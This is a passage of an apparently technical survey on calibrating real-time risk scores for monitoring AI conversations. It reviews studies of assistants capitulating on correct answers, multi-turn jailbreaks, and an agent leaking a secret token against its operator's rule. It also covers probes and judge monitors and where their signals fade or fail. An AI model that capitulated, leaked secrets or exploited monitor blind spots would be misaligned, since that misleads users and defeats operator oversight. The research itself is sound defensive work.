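# Calibrating real-time behavioral risk scores for conversational AI monitoring

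## What a per-turn risk score measures

A per-turn risk score is a number that monitoring software assigns to a conversation between a person and an AI system after each exchange. The more trouble the software estimates, the higher the score. Operators of large chat services already run monitors to catch people who want help with weapons or hacking. The scores discussed here cover three failures by the AI itself. Capitulation is abandoning a correct answer or a justified refusal under pressure that gives no good reason to. Deception is asserting or implying something that the AI's own evidence or elicited beliefs contradict. Manipulation is influencing a person by exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgment. An operator who catches such a failure early enough can hold back a reply, warn the person or call in a human reviewer.

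For example, a user might ask an assistant whether 1900 was a leap year. It was not, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

| Turn | What happens | Risk score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The user asks; the assistant answers no and gives the rule | 0.04 |
| 2 | The user doubts it; the assistant repeats the answer | 0.10 |
| 3 | The user claims twenty years of teaching history; the assistant holds | 0.22 |
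| 4 | The user claims that every colleague agrees; the assistant holds, with an apology | 0.41 |
| 5 | The user asks what weekday 1 March 1900 was; the assistant answers Thursday | 0.27 |
| 6 | The user comes back angry; the assistant allows that "it depends on the calendar" | 0.63 |
| 7 | The user demands a plain yes; the assistant agrees that 1900 was a leap year | 0.91 |
| 8 | The user wants a worksheet; the assistant writes the error into it | 0.94 |

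Each row is one turn, consisting of a user message and the AI's reply. The AI capitulates at turn 7. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.6, the first alarm comes at turn 6, so the lead time (the number of turns between the first alarm and the failure) is one turn. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 moves the first alarm to turn 4 and increases the lead time to three turns. But if the user had left satisfied after turn 5, the alarm at turn 4 would have been false.

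### What a score has to specify

A risk score can be judged too high or too low only after the monitor's designers have fixed the behavior it predicts, the information the monitor reads, when the monitor reads it, and the prediction horizon. For example, the 0.27 at turn 5 is far too high as the probability that the assistant is capitulating at that turn, where it is naming a weekday, but it looks low as the probability of a capitulation by turn 7.

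It can be hard to decide when the behavior has occurred, such as whether the hedge at turn 6 already counts as a capitulation. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), a study of models under repeated pushback, defines the event strictly as the first answer labeled inconsistent with the correct one the model started from. The ambiguity is worse in work on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets mark a conversation as positive when a user merely attempts a jailbreak, while others do so only when the model gives in. Under the looser rule, the leap-year conversation would count as positive by turn 3 regardless of what the assistant did next, so a score trained on such labels measures the user's behavior.

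The score also depends on how much of the conversation the monitor is given. From the reply at turn 7 alone, a monitor can detect a false statement about the calendar, but it needs turn 1 to detect that the assistant has reversed itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the same problem with dangerous chemistry. Attackers got a model to replace chemical names with innocent words, and a classifier that read the replies without the prompts could miss the meaning.

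When a reply is scored matters because chat systems display each token (a word or a piece of one) as they produce it. *SentGuard* (2026) scores after each sentence, as a middle course between scoring every token and scoring once at the end. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator who waits for the end must either hold back the whole reply or let the person read it before the score arrives. For a score about later turns, the end of the current reply is soon enough.

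The horizon is how far ahead the score applies. In the leap-year case, "within the next two turns" is true at turns 5 and 6. "In this turn" is true at turn 7, and also at turn 8 if repeating the error counts. "At some point in this conversation" is true from the start. A perfect monitor would therefore produce quite different scores for the same eight turns, depending on which horizon its designers chose.

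### Detection and forecasting

Detection estimates whether a failure is happening in this turn. Forecasting estimates whether one will happen within a stated number of turns.

The distinction between detecting harm and forecasting it also applies within a single reply. If a reply has announced instructions for a bomb but not yet given any, a detector can correctly score it as safe so far, while a forecaster should give it a high risk score. Kavumba and colleagues built a forecaster for this situation by sampling sixteen possible continuations of a partial reply, having a safety model rate each completed version for harm, and training their own model to predict the average rating.

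Across turns, the usual approach is to predict when the failure will come. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, estimate a separate probability that the first failure arrives exactly one turn ahead, two turns ahead, and so on up to a horizon H. The risk score is the sum of those probabilities. Li and colleagues get to a similar quantity through survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. Write S(t) for the probability that the assistant is still holding to its answer after turn t. Given that it has held so far, the risk over the next two turns is

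risk(t) = 1 − S(t + 2) / S(t).

If 80% of comparable conversations survive turn 5 and 60% survive turn 7, the risk at turn 5 is 1 − 0.60/0.80, or 25%.

Some forecasters have no fixed horizon. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) studies online arguments between people, where a personal attack may come at any point or never. It separates two tasks that a fixed threshold combines: estimating the risk, and deciding whether to raise the alarm now or wait for another message. Waiting can help because risk can fall again. For the same reason, *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) treats a forecast as something to revise after every message and rewards a model that withdraws a mistaken warning.

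Forecasts are also harder to grade than detections, which a reviewer can check by looking at the turn. Checking a forecast means waiting for the outcome, and if the operator steps in, nobody finds out what would have happened. Training adds a subtler problem. Kim and colleagues explain that the derailment data has labels only for whole conversations, so developers train models to predict the last message from everything before it. That pushes the models toward detecting tension that is already there, which may be, to a fair extent, what a system sold as a forecaster does.

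### Four sources of scores

A guard model is a language model trained to label the text of messages or replies as safe or unsafe. The probability it assigns to its verdict can serve as the risk score, as in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026). The models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) are typical. They have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, with one version for complete text and another that scores each token as it appears. Their harm categories for replies range from violence to copyright but don't include capitulation or manipulation by the AI, so turn 7 would fall outside the list. A developer can write the missing category for a guard that takes its rules at run time, such as the one in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Using a guard requires running a second, usually smaller, model. Cunningham and colleagues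 cite a 23% computation overhead for an earlier generation of Anthropic's trained classifiers.

A judge model is a general language model with a prompt that tells it what to rate. It needs no special training, can take in the whole conversation, and can be prompted to rate any behavior that someone can put into words. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had a judge rate each turn of simulated mental-health conversations from 1 to 10 on several kinds of risk. Its ratings of concerning behavior correlated with individual clinicians' ratings at 0.49, and the clinicians' ratings correlated with one another at 0.41. The judge therefore did about as well as a second clinician, though agreement was modest in both cases. Judges are the expensive option. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes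 For Gemini*, note that checking all traffic with a comparably capable model could double the bill. Rereading the conversation at every turn adds to the cost. A judge that starts from the beginning after each of eight equal turns processes 36 turns of text, although caching earlier computation recovers some of this.

A probe is a small classifier that developers train on the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing each token. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little work. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model monitor. Probes slow serving more than this figure suggests, because scores have to arrive before the tokens go out. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a 4.8%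 loss of output at 64 simultaneous users when the probe shared hardware with the model, and 0.6% when it had its own extra processor. *PGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026) reports 0.82 to 2.26% for a similar design. A probe may pick up information that never reaches the text, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside customers of a closed model do not have. Developers also generally have to train a new probe for each new model.

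The last source is a statistical model fitted to features of the dialogue. Li and colleagues use the length of the user's message, the subject and difficulty of the question, which AI is answering, and above all how far each message moves in meaning from what came before. They measure this movement by turning text into lists of numbers (embeddings) and computing the distances between them. Lin and colleagues feed embeddings of whole turns into a small neural network, which adds about 48 milliseconds per turn, or 1.4% of the time the monitored model needs to reply. These models need little compute and no access to the monitored model's internals, but their features capture only a thin summary of the dialogue. In the leap-year case, message-to-message distance would reflect the abrupt return to an old topic at turn 6, but not whether 1900 was a leap year.

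Operators can combine sources. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. Choosing the signal that needs the least compute can make detection worse. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced an external scorer of mathematical reasoning with the generating model's own confidence in its words, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to around half, at a false alarm rate near 30%.

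### Counting errors

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 eight-turn conversations in which a user presses an assistant to drop a correct answer. The assistant drops it in 40 of them, so the base rate, or share of conversations with the failure, is 4%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant capitulates | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Assistant holds | 96 | 864 | 960 |
| Total | 126 | 874 | 1,000 |

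Recall is the share of real failures that raise an alarm, here 30 of 40, or 75%. (Schirmer and colleagues call this "power"; Lin and colleagues use an "early warning rate", which counts only warnings that come before the failure.) The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, 96 of 960, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures, 30 of 126, or 24%. Precision depends on the base rate of failures as well as on the monitor, so a benchmark with a much higher share of failures than live traffic will overstate it.

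That 10% is a rate per conversation. If each of the 96 harmless conversations it flagged had only one false alarm, the monitor raised 96 false alarms over 7,680 harmless turns, a false positive rate of 1.25% per turn. Both rates are correct, but confusing them produces an eightfold error. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the rate per session, reasoning that a single false flag is enough to interrupt someone's work.

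The table describes one threshold, while AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves) covers all of them. It equals the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random non-failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. If each conversation's score is the highest among its turns, the table is enough to put bounds on the AUROC. There are 40 × 960 = 38,400 pairs of a failure and a non-failure. In 30 × 864 of them (67.5%), only the failure raised an alarm, so it must have scored higher. In another 10 × 96 (2.5%), only the non-failure raised an alarm, so the failure scored lower. The order in the other 30% depends on the exact scores, so the AUROC is between 0.675 and 0.975.

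AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose, so Alfano and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates below 10%. On one benchmark of isolated requests, their probe had the best full AUROC but scored lower than all three language models in the comparison on the narrower measure.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the cases scored 10%, about 10% fail. A score can be perfect on the first count and dreadful on the second. Take ten conversations with these scores:

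0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45

Suppose the assistant capitulates in the first two conversations and not in the other eight. Every failure outranks every non-failure, so the AUROC is 1. But the last eight scores add up to 5.0, so if they are read as probabilities, the expected number of failures among those conversations is five, and there were none. (Ten cases is a small sample, but if those eight scores were true and independent probabilities, all eight conversations would be clean only about once in 3,800 tries.) Dividing all ten scores by ten leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged, but lowers the expected total to 0.675 failures, when there were two. A monitor that gave every conversation 0.20 would be well calibrated on this set, with two failures in ten, but it couldn't distinguish the failures from the rest.

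Real monitors can also rank conversations about equally well but differ in calibration. Two of the survival models that Li and colleagues fitted scored 0.861 and 0.874 for ranking, on a measure related to AUROC for time-to-event data. The average squared error of their probabilities was 0.344 for one and 0.180 for the other. That error reflects both ranking and calibration, but since the ranking hardly differed, most of the gap is presumably due to calibration. Statistical methods can measure miscalibration and correct it without changing the ranking.

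An operator who only wants to review the day's hundred worst conversations can rely on ranking alone. To decide whether the 0.63 at turn 6 justifies an interruption, the operator needs to convert the score into a probability, correct it for the base rate in real traffic, and combine it with the other turns' scores to judge the conversation. The operator then needs to set a threshold, choose a response that suits the alarm, and maintain the system, since the model and its users will both change after launch.

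## Predicting capitulation

Anyone who trains or grades a monitor for capitulation needs labels that distinguish capitulation from correction and from empathy without concession, and many published labels don't. In the leap-year conversation, the assistant's "yes" is a capitulation. It would have been a correction if the user had mentioned, just before turn 7, that the worksheet was about Russia, which kept the Julian calendar until 1918. In that calendar, 1900 was a leap year. If the assistant had instead replied that it could see why this was frustrating, but the answer was still no, it would have shown some empathy without conceding anything.

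### What counts as giving in

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated conversations, has separate rules for how an assistant should respond to pressure, new evidence and feelings. An assistant breaks the first rule if it drops a supported position because the user insists, gets upset or claims status. It breaks the second if it refuses to change its position when the user offers new facts or reasoning. The third, scored on a separate scale, requires it to acknowledge feelings the user has described, which it can do while disagreeing. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks merge these behaviors. One counts any change of answer after a rebuttal as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and another can penalize warranted warmth as if it were yielding.

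Treating every change of answer as a capitulation is a serious problem for a monitor, because many changes are improvements. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, put multiple-choice questions to four small open models, told each one "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and let it reply before giving a final answer. With up to 1,024 tokens for the reply, Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Since 66% of its initial answers were right, about 90 answers per 1,000 questions went from right to wrong and about 147 went from wrong to right. A monitor that labeled all of these changes capitulations would be wrong more than six times in ten. When replies were cut off at 96 tokens, about 55 answers went from right to wrong and 42 from wrong to right, so the same monitor would score much better on a benchmark that allows only short replies.

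Apologetic wording is no better as a label. OLMo-2 7B, another model Lee tested, opened 80% of its full-length replies with a concession such as "You're right" but gave up only 19.7% of its correct answers.

The grading method also moves the count. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two models trivia questions and pushed back on the answers. A cheap way to grade the second answer is to search it for the correct string. But a reply like "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the word "Mars", so the search marks it correct. When Aamir and Bin Adil had a judge model decide which answer each reply finally committed to, measured capitulation rose by 18 percentage points for one model and 24 for the other. (Their own first attempt had a similar bug. The program looked for the verdict "CORRECT" and found it inside "INCORRECT",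 which gave a very small model a perfect score.)

Their labels also distinguish a flip, where the model commits to a different, wrong answer, from an abandonment, where it withdraws its answer and offers no other. Llama-3.2-1B abandoned its answer in 8.2% of episodes and Qwen2.5-1.5B in 1.4%, while their flip rates were nearly equal at 43% and 42%. A monitor trained only on flips would have no examples of abandonment to learn from.

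Judges make mistakes too. In a follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) compared their judge with one author's annotations of 200 replies, and the two agreed on 81%. Running the same models at lower numerical precision also changed about one label in ten. Errors of this size limit any predictor's measured accuracy, because a correct prediction will sometimes be scored against a wrong label.

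### Conceding when the user is right or wrong

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, offers a way to score an assistant that should concede to some users but not others. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to seven models. For each model, the researchers collected questions it consistently answered right and questions it consistently answered wrong. A simulated user then pushed toward a wrong answer in the first group and toward the right answer in the second, using the same wording in both.

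Let H be the share of conversations in which the model concedes when the user is right, and F the share in which it concedes when the user is wrong. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity, d′, measures how much more readily the model concedes to correct users than to incorrect ones. Bias, c, measures its overall reluctance to concede, and is negative for a model that concedes easily. For example, an assistant that concedes to 84% of correct users and 16% of incorrect users has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Another that concedes to 98% and 50% of them, respectively, also has a d′ of about 2, but its c is about −1. The second assistant capitulates to incorrect users about three times as often, though it distinguishes them from correct users equally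 well.

Basta and colleagues found large differences between models on both measures. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 and conceded to wrong users in at most 25% of conversations. Llama 3.3 70B conceded in 96 to 100% of conversations, whether or not the user was right. When the researchers instructed Llama to revise only on evidence that survived a re-check, its rate of concession to users who claimed authority fell from 97% to 11% when the user was wrong and from 99% to 38% when the user was right. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from Llama conceding less often regardless of who was right.

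A predictor of capitulation can go wrong in the same way. If its training labels record only that the model conceded, it learns to predict concession and will flag users who have caught a real error. To build better labels, developers need questions with known answers. Operators often do not know the correct answers to questions in live traffic, so the problem is hard to fix after launch.

### What is predictable before any pushback

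Lee used the probability that each model gave to its chosen letter, before any challenge, to predict which right answers the model would abandon. This confidence score alone reached an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.80, depending on the model and the reply length. Adding a probe on the model's hidden states at the same moment raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 in three of four runs and had no detectable effect in the fourth, which was the smallest. The probe alone never significantly outperformed the confidence score.

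An outside customer who can't see token probabilities can estimate something similar by asking the same question repeatedly. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, drew 21 answers to each of 240 moral questions from closed models and looked at how evenly the answers split. They then replayed each question with a line of pushback and again with the line deleted, so that they could subtract the changes that happen anyway. A mildly confident opposing opinion changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often on questions where the draws had split than on questions where all 21 agreed. (These questions have no agreed right answer, so the changes are movement rather than error.)

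Confidence does not guarantee that a model will keep its answer, though. Even with full replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. Huang and Zhang found that for the three models most easily moved by opinions, questions with unanimous draws accounted for about half of the total effect because there were so many of them. An operator who monitored only uncertain answers would miss many capitulations.

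The kind of pressure also matters, but its effect varies by model. In Huang and Zhang's data, a model's tendency to yield to a stated opinion was almost unrelated to its tendency to yield to a bare challenge (average rank correlation −0.01). Aamir and Bin Adil found that "Are you sure?" worked better than an emotional appeal on Qwen2.5-1.5B and worse on Llama-3.2-1B. A monitor trained on one model to recognize dangerous user messages could therefore be badly wrong about another.

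None of these early scores says when the failure will come.

### A monitor built from survival analysis

The monitor by Li and colleagues is meant to predict when a model will capitulate. Their data come from 700 questions put to nine models, each followed by up to eight scripted challenges. They kept only conversations that began with a right answer. Those still correct after eight challenges are "censored", meaning the model might have failed later, after observation ended.

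The basic quantity is the hazard h(t), the probability that the first wrong answer comes at turn t given that none came before. To survive to turn t, a conversation has to get through every turn up to it, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

The monitor's risk score for the next two turns depends only on the hazards at those turns, because the earlier ones cancel:

risk(t) = 1 − (1 − h(t + 1)) × (1 − h(t + 2)).

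The 25% risk calculated earlier for turn 5 could come from hazards of 10% at turn 6 and 16.7% at turn 7, since 0.90 × 0.833 = 0.75.

To get S(t) for a particular conversation, Li and colleagues fit an accelerated failure time model, in which each feature stretches or shrinks the expected time to failure. In the version they used for monitoring,

S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)^k],

where λ sets the time scale and depends on the features, and k sets whether the hazard rises or falls over time. If k is above 1, risk climbs with the turn number even when nothing else changes. With λ = 8 and k = 2, for instance, the two-turn risk is 12% after turn 1 and 31% after turn 5. Part of such a monitor is therefore a clock, and a comparison with a rule that sees only the turn number would show how large a part. Li and colleagues compared it with a threshold on drift instead.

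Drift here means movement in meaning. Prompt-to-prompt drift is one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of consecutive user messages, so it is near 0 for a paraphrase and larger for an abrupt change. A second feature measures the distance between the conversation so far and the new message. A third, cumulative drift, is the sum of all prompt-to-prompt distances so far. Abrupt drift was associated with much earlier failure, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o.

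It's unclear how much of this would carry over to real users. Six of the eight challenges are fixed sentences, such as "Are you sure?" and "I don't agree with you. Think again." The distance between any two of these sentences is the same in every conversation, so the drift feature may mostly reflect the order of the scripted lines.

Li and colleagues report the monitor's alarms on 140 test conversations, of which 88 failed and 52 survived.

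| | Monitor | Drift threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failing conversations with an alarm before the failure | 76% | 62% |
| Surviving conversations with an alarm | 19% | 32% |

Among the failures it caught, the median lead time was 2 turns and the mean was 2.3. These are good results for a monitor that uses so little compute, but 63% of the test conversations failed, and precision would be much lower at the failure rates of live traffic. The sample of 140 conversations is also oddly small. The full data set has 36,951 turns, with at most nine per conversation, so it has over 4,000 conversations, and the held-out fifth should contain more than 800. The description of the monitoring test gives no rule for choosing the 140.

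### Whether the monitor uses turns it has not seen

Li and colleagues define the risk at turn t from the history up to turn t. But their accelerated failure time model takes one set of features for each conversation, including summaries of its drift, and they don't say at which turn those summaries stop. They may have computed the summaries over the whole recorded conversation, in which case the score at turn 2 already reflects turns 3 to 8, and some of the lead time comes from information a live monitor wouldn't have. Or they may have recomputed the summaries after every turn. The monitor could then run live, but it would be applying a model fitted to whole-conversation summaries to partial ones.

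One of their results suggests a problem with the evaluation. For one version of the model, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities is 0.000 at round 8, which requires near-certain and correct predictions about every scored conversation. That isn't believable as a forecast if a sizable share of conversations survive. The calculation may have left out the survivors, whose later fate is unknown, in which case a model could score perfectly by predicting that every conversation fails by round 8. Features that leak the outcome could also contribute. In either case, the large gap in squared error between their survival models is weaker evidence about calibration than it appears.

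Li and colleagues found that conversations with more cumulative drift lasted longer. They call this drift protective and suggest that models adapt as a conversation moves. But cumulative drift is a running total that can only grow. If every message were 0.5 away from the last and drift had no effect on failure, a conversation that failed at turn 2 would end with a total of 0.5, one that failed at turn 6 with 2.5, and one that survived all eight turns with 3.5. A regression on those totals would show a strong protective effect, even though the longer conversations had more drift only because they survived longer.

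Li and colleagues argue that the effect is real because it appears in two kinds of model. The Cox regression provides the better evidence because it can compare conversations at the same turn, when their totals contain the same number of steps. Even in that comparison, though, the conversations still running after several large jumps are the ones robust enough to have survived them. The artifact would be worst in the accelerated failure time model, which uses whole-conversation summaries, so the agreement between the two models is only weak confirmation. Li and colleagues also report conflicting results. Elsewhere, they define high-risk conversations as the top quarter by cumulative drift and report a median survival of 4.2 rounds, against at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. A refit that used only the turns so far and compared conversations of equal length would resolve most of these questions.

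### Forecasting jailbreaks

A study of jailbreaks shows how large such an artifact can get. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, generated 7,525 attacks in which an attacking model escalates its requests over as many as eight turns. They embedded the messages, described each conversation as a path, and trained simple classifiers to predict from the path's shape whether the attack would succeed. The AUROC was 0.991. However, a successful attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while a failed one ran to the limit of eight, so the classifier only had to recognize a long conversation. Deleting the turn count from the features didn't help, because the length of the path grows with every turn and carried the same information. (Path length is a close relative of cumulative drift.)

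When Ozmen and Majumdar cut every conversation to its first six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. It was about 0.65 with the first four turns and 0.61 with the first two, so there was a weak signal early on. Llama Guard 4, a model built to detect harmful content, did no better than chance on the first four turns.

Lin and colleagues report much higher figures for their forecaster, RECAST. It warned of 88.3% of failures, with a mean lead time of 2.41 turns and false alarms on 12.3% of benign conversations. But Ozmen and Majumdar's data contains only attacks, so their forecaster has to predict whether the model will give in. Lin and colleagues' task is to distinguish harmful conversations from benign ones, which a forecaster can do well by recognizing the user's intent, with little information about the model's resistance.

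Their data are also constructed, with 5,000 harmful conversations from public attack collections and 5,000 benign ones, some of which they made by rewriting dangerous turns into safety-minded ones. They matched the lengths of the conversations, which guards against the artifact above. But the one-to-one balance is very different from live traffic, and nobody has reported the false alarm rate on ordinary users.

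Even on these data, the warning is weaker further ahead of the failure. As the failure approached, the average gap between the scores of harmful and benign conversations grew from 0.15 to 0.41, 0.56 and finally 0.69. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 increased the average lead time from 2.07 to 3.32 turns, but raised false alarms from 9.8% to 18.6%. The score is meant to predict failure within the next three turns, so an average lead of 3.32 implies that many of those alarms were premature by the forecaster's own definition.

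When Lin and colleagues used the alarms to defend three models, the average success rate of attacks fell from 71.5% to 45.9%. An existing defense that reads the conversation history without forecasting lowered it to 45.7%.

### The call that gives in

The most careful measurement of fading comes from *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), in which both parties are AI agents. One agent, the target, received a file containing a secret, such as a deployment token, along with its operator's rule never to share it. A second agent needed the secret and asked for it over up to 20 rounds. In one episode, the target refused four rounds in a row, then posted the token after the other agent described the request as a routine handoff between agents.

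Several features of the design make the results easier to trust than most. The secret is a random string, so detecting a leak doesn't require a judge. The same model leaks in some episodes and refuses in others. Qwen3-32B leaked in 66 of the 152 development episodes with pressure and in none of the 78 without it. Raghav compared each leaking call (one request to the model) only with non-leaking calls from the same scenario and round. A round can contain several calls. A score based only on the turn number therefore gets exactly 0.5, so turn number alone can't account for a higher result.

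The main detector is a probe that reads the target's activations at the last token of its input, before the target writes anything. Raghav trained a separate version for each of several questions about the same calls.

| Question | Episodes | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will this call leak? | test | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Will this call leak? | development | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Will the next call leak? | development | 0.75 | 0.62 |
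| Will a leak come this round or next? | development | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Will this episode ever leak? | development | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Raghav kept the later test episodes out of training, but they reuse the development scenarios. For the development episodes, each scenario's scores come from a probe trained on the other five scenarios. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasons privately before it answers, and a second probe on that reasoning did better than the first. It had an AUROC of 0.91 on the test episodes and caught 14 of their 26 leaking calls.

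For Qwen3-32B, Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in benign control episodes. On the test episodes, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82% recall) and flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the target never leaked. Precision was 24%, so about three in four flags were false. That may be tolerable if a flag sends one call to a reviewer. If a flag halts the agent, the relevant error rate is the share of harmless episodes with at least one flag. These episodes had a median of 23 scored calls, so if flags were independent at a 5% rate, 69% of the episodes (1 − 0.95²³) would have at least one. The observed share was 59%, because flags cluster in the same episodes.

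With a threshold strict enough to flag only about one refusing episode in twenty, the probe caught 26% of the leaking ones. Raghav chose that threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off. A threshold chosen to meet the same target on the training episodes flagged 29% of refusing test episodes. Requiring agreement from a second detector that read the same input didn't help, since the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes and the probe alone caught 10.

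Access to activations gave the probe only a small advantage over a text classifier that counts words and was trained on the same labeled calls. The classifier scored 0.96 on the test episodes against the probe's 0.98, a difference within the noise, and trailed by about 0.04 on the development episodes. Jev, a commercial language-model monitor that was given the same question but not trained on the labels, scored 0.75 on the test episodes. At a slightly lower flag rate than the probe's, it caught 10 of the 38 leaking calls. On gpt-oss-20b it did worse than chance. Most of the probe's advantage over an off-the-shelf monitor thus comes from labeled examples. This is encouraging for customers of closed models, who cannot read activations but may be able to collect such examples.

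The probe also has the label problem. When Raghav replayed leaking calls under a rule that permitted sharing, the median score did not change. In new episodes, the probe flagged nearly every disclosure made right after the target read the secret, whether or not the rule allowed it. When the target had not just read the secret, the probe flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones. It mostly detects that the target is about to disclose the secret, and only secondarily that the target is giving in.

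These figures may not carry over to chat. The six scenarios share one template, and an exact string is about the easiest failure to define. Models that give up correct answers also don't necessarily break rules. When Basta and colleagues tested their seven models as customer-support agents, five never changed an account for an unverified user, however hard the user pressed. One of the five was Llama 3.3 70B, which had given up nearly every correct answer.

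### Looking for capitulation inside the model

The evidence from activations is weaker for dropped answers. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a "capitulation direction", a direction in activation space that separates conversations in which the model will drop its answer from those in which it will keep it. In their first attempt, on 52 episodes, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 when tested on the same episodes used to find it, but only 0.53 when whole questions were held out. On the full sample, it scored 0.58 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.55 for Llama-3.2-1B, well below the 0.70 they had set in advance as the minimum for a usable signal. The same procedure perfectly detected whether a conversation contained any pushback, so the method itself worked.

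Their follow-up on eight models found that the result depends on model size. No model up to 3 billion parameters passed the 0.70 threshold. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.78, the 14B version 0.72, and Llama-3.1-8B 0.71. Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the direction from the model's activations to test whether it affected the behavior. In Qwen2.5-7B, the flip rate fell by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3), about a quarter of all flips. In Llama-3.1-8B, the removal had no detectable effect. So a usable direction seems to exist in some models of 7 billion parameters and up, but there is evidence that it helps cause the behavior in only one of them.

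Lee found a small gain from hidden states in a 4-billion-parameter model. This probably doesn't contradict Aamir and Bin Adil, who used only questions on which a model flipped under some pushbacks and held under others. That selection removes most of the effect of question difficulty, which Lee's probe could use. Lee also trained a probe solely on wrong answers, to separate those the model would correct from those it would keep. With truncated replies, this probe also predicted which right answers the model would abandon, but with full replies it didn't improve on predictions from confidence alone. A probe tested on short replies may therefore be detecting a general readiness to change answers, whether they are right or wrong.

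Raghav describes an unpublished 2026 manuscript, *Before the model caves*, that studies the prediction of capitulation most directly. Saraogi and colleagues read hidden states at each turn while a user pressed a model to drop a correct answer, and found a weak signal that varied from model to model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, report that compressed summaries of hidden states predict sycophancy early in a reply. Such a prediction could leave time to stop the reply partway, but it gives no warning a turn ahead.

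### How fast the signal fades

In Raghav's development data for Qwen3-32B, the probe beats chance by 0.46 on the call that leaks, by 0.25 one call earlier, and by 0.03 when predicting whether the episode will ever leak.

Lee got about 0.75 before any pushback, while Raghav got only 0.53 for the eventual outcome from much further into the conversation, because the two measure different things. Lee's score identifies which questions a model gives fragile answers to. Raghav compares calls within the same scenario, which excludes differences between tasks and leaves only whether a particular run will end badly. That seems to be close to unpredictable until just before it happens. An operator can therefore know in advance which answers are fragile, and can often know at the last moment that the assistant is about to abandon one. The evidence for a reliable warning between those two points comes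 mainly from Li and colleagues, whose features may include later turns, and from Lin and colleagues, whose conversations are constructed and whose forecaster has access to the attacker's intentions.

A monitor may get little warning before a model capitulates. Basta and colleagues measured how likely models were to concede at each turn, if they had not already conceded, as users escalated the pressure. The chance was highest at the first challenge in 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and whether the user was right. When a model gives in at the first challenge, the monitor has no earlier pressure to base a prediction on, and it can act only after the user's message arrives and before the reply goes out.

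## Predicting deception and manipulation

A researcher who knows the right answer can label a capitulation by checking whether the assistant abandons that answer, but the transcript often lacks the information needed to label deception or manipulation. When the assistant in the leap-year conversation agrees that 1900 was a leap year, it is deceiving the user only if it still represents the claim as false. The user's insistence may instead have changed what the assistant represents as true, and the reply would read the same in both cases.

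Whether a statement is manipulative depends on the listener. An assistant that says a payment plan "would take the pressure off" is making ordinary sales talk to a customer with savings, but it may be exploiting a customer who has just said that money is tight. The assistant may also be pursuing a sales target from the operator's hidden instructions, which people reading the conversation can't see.

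### What counts as evidence of belief

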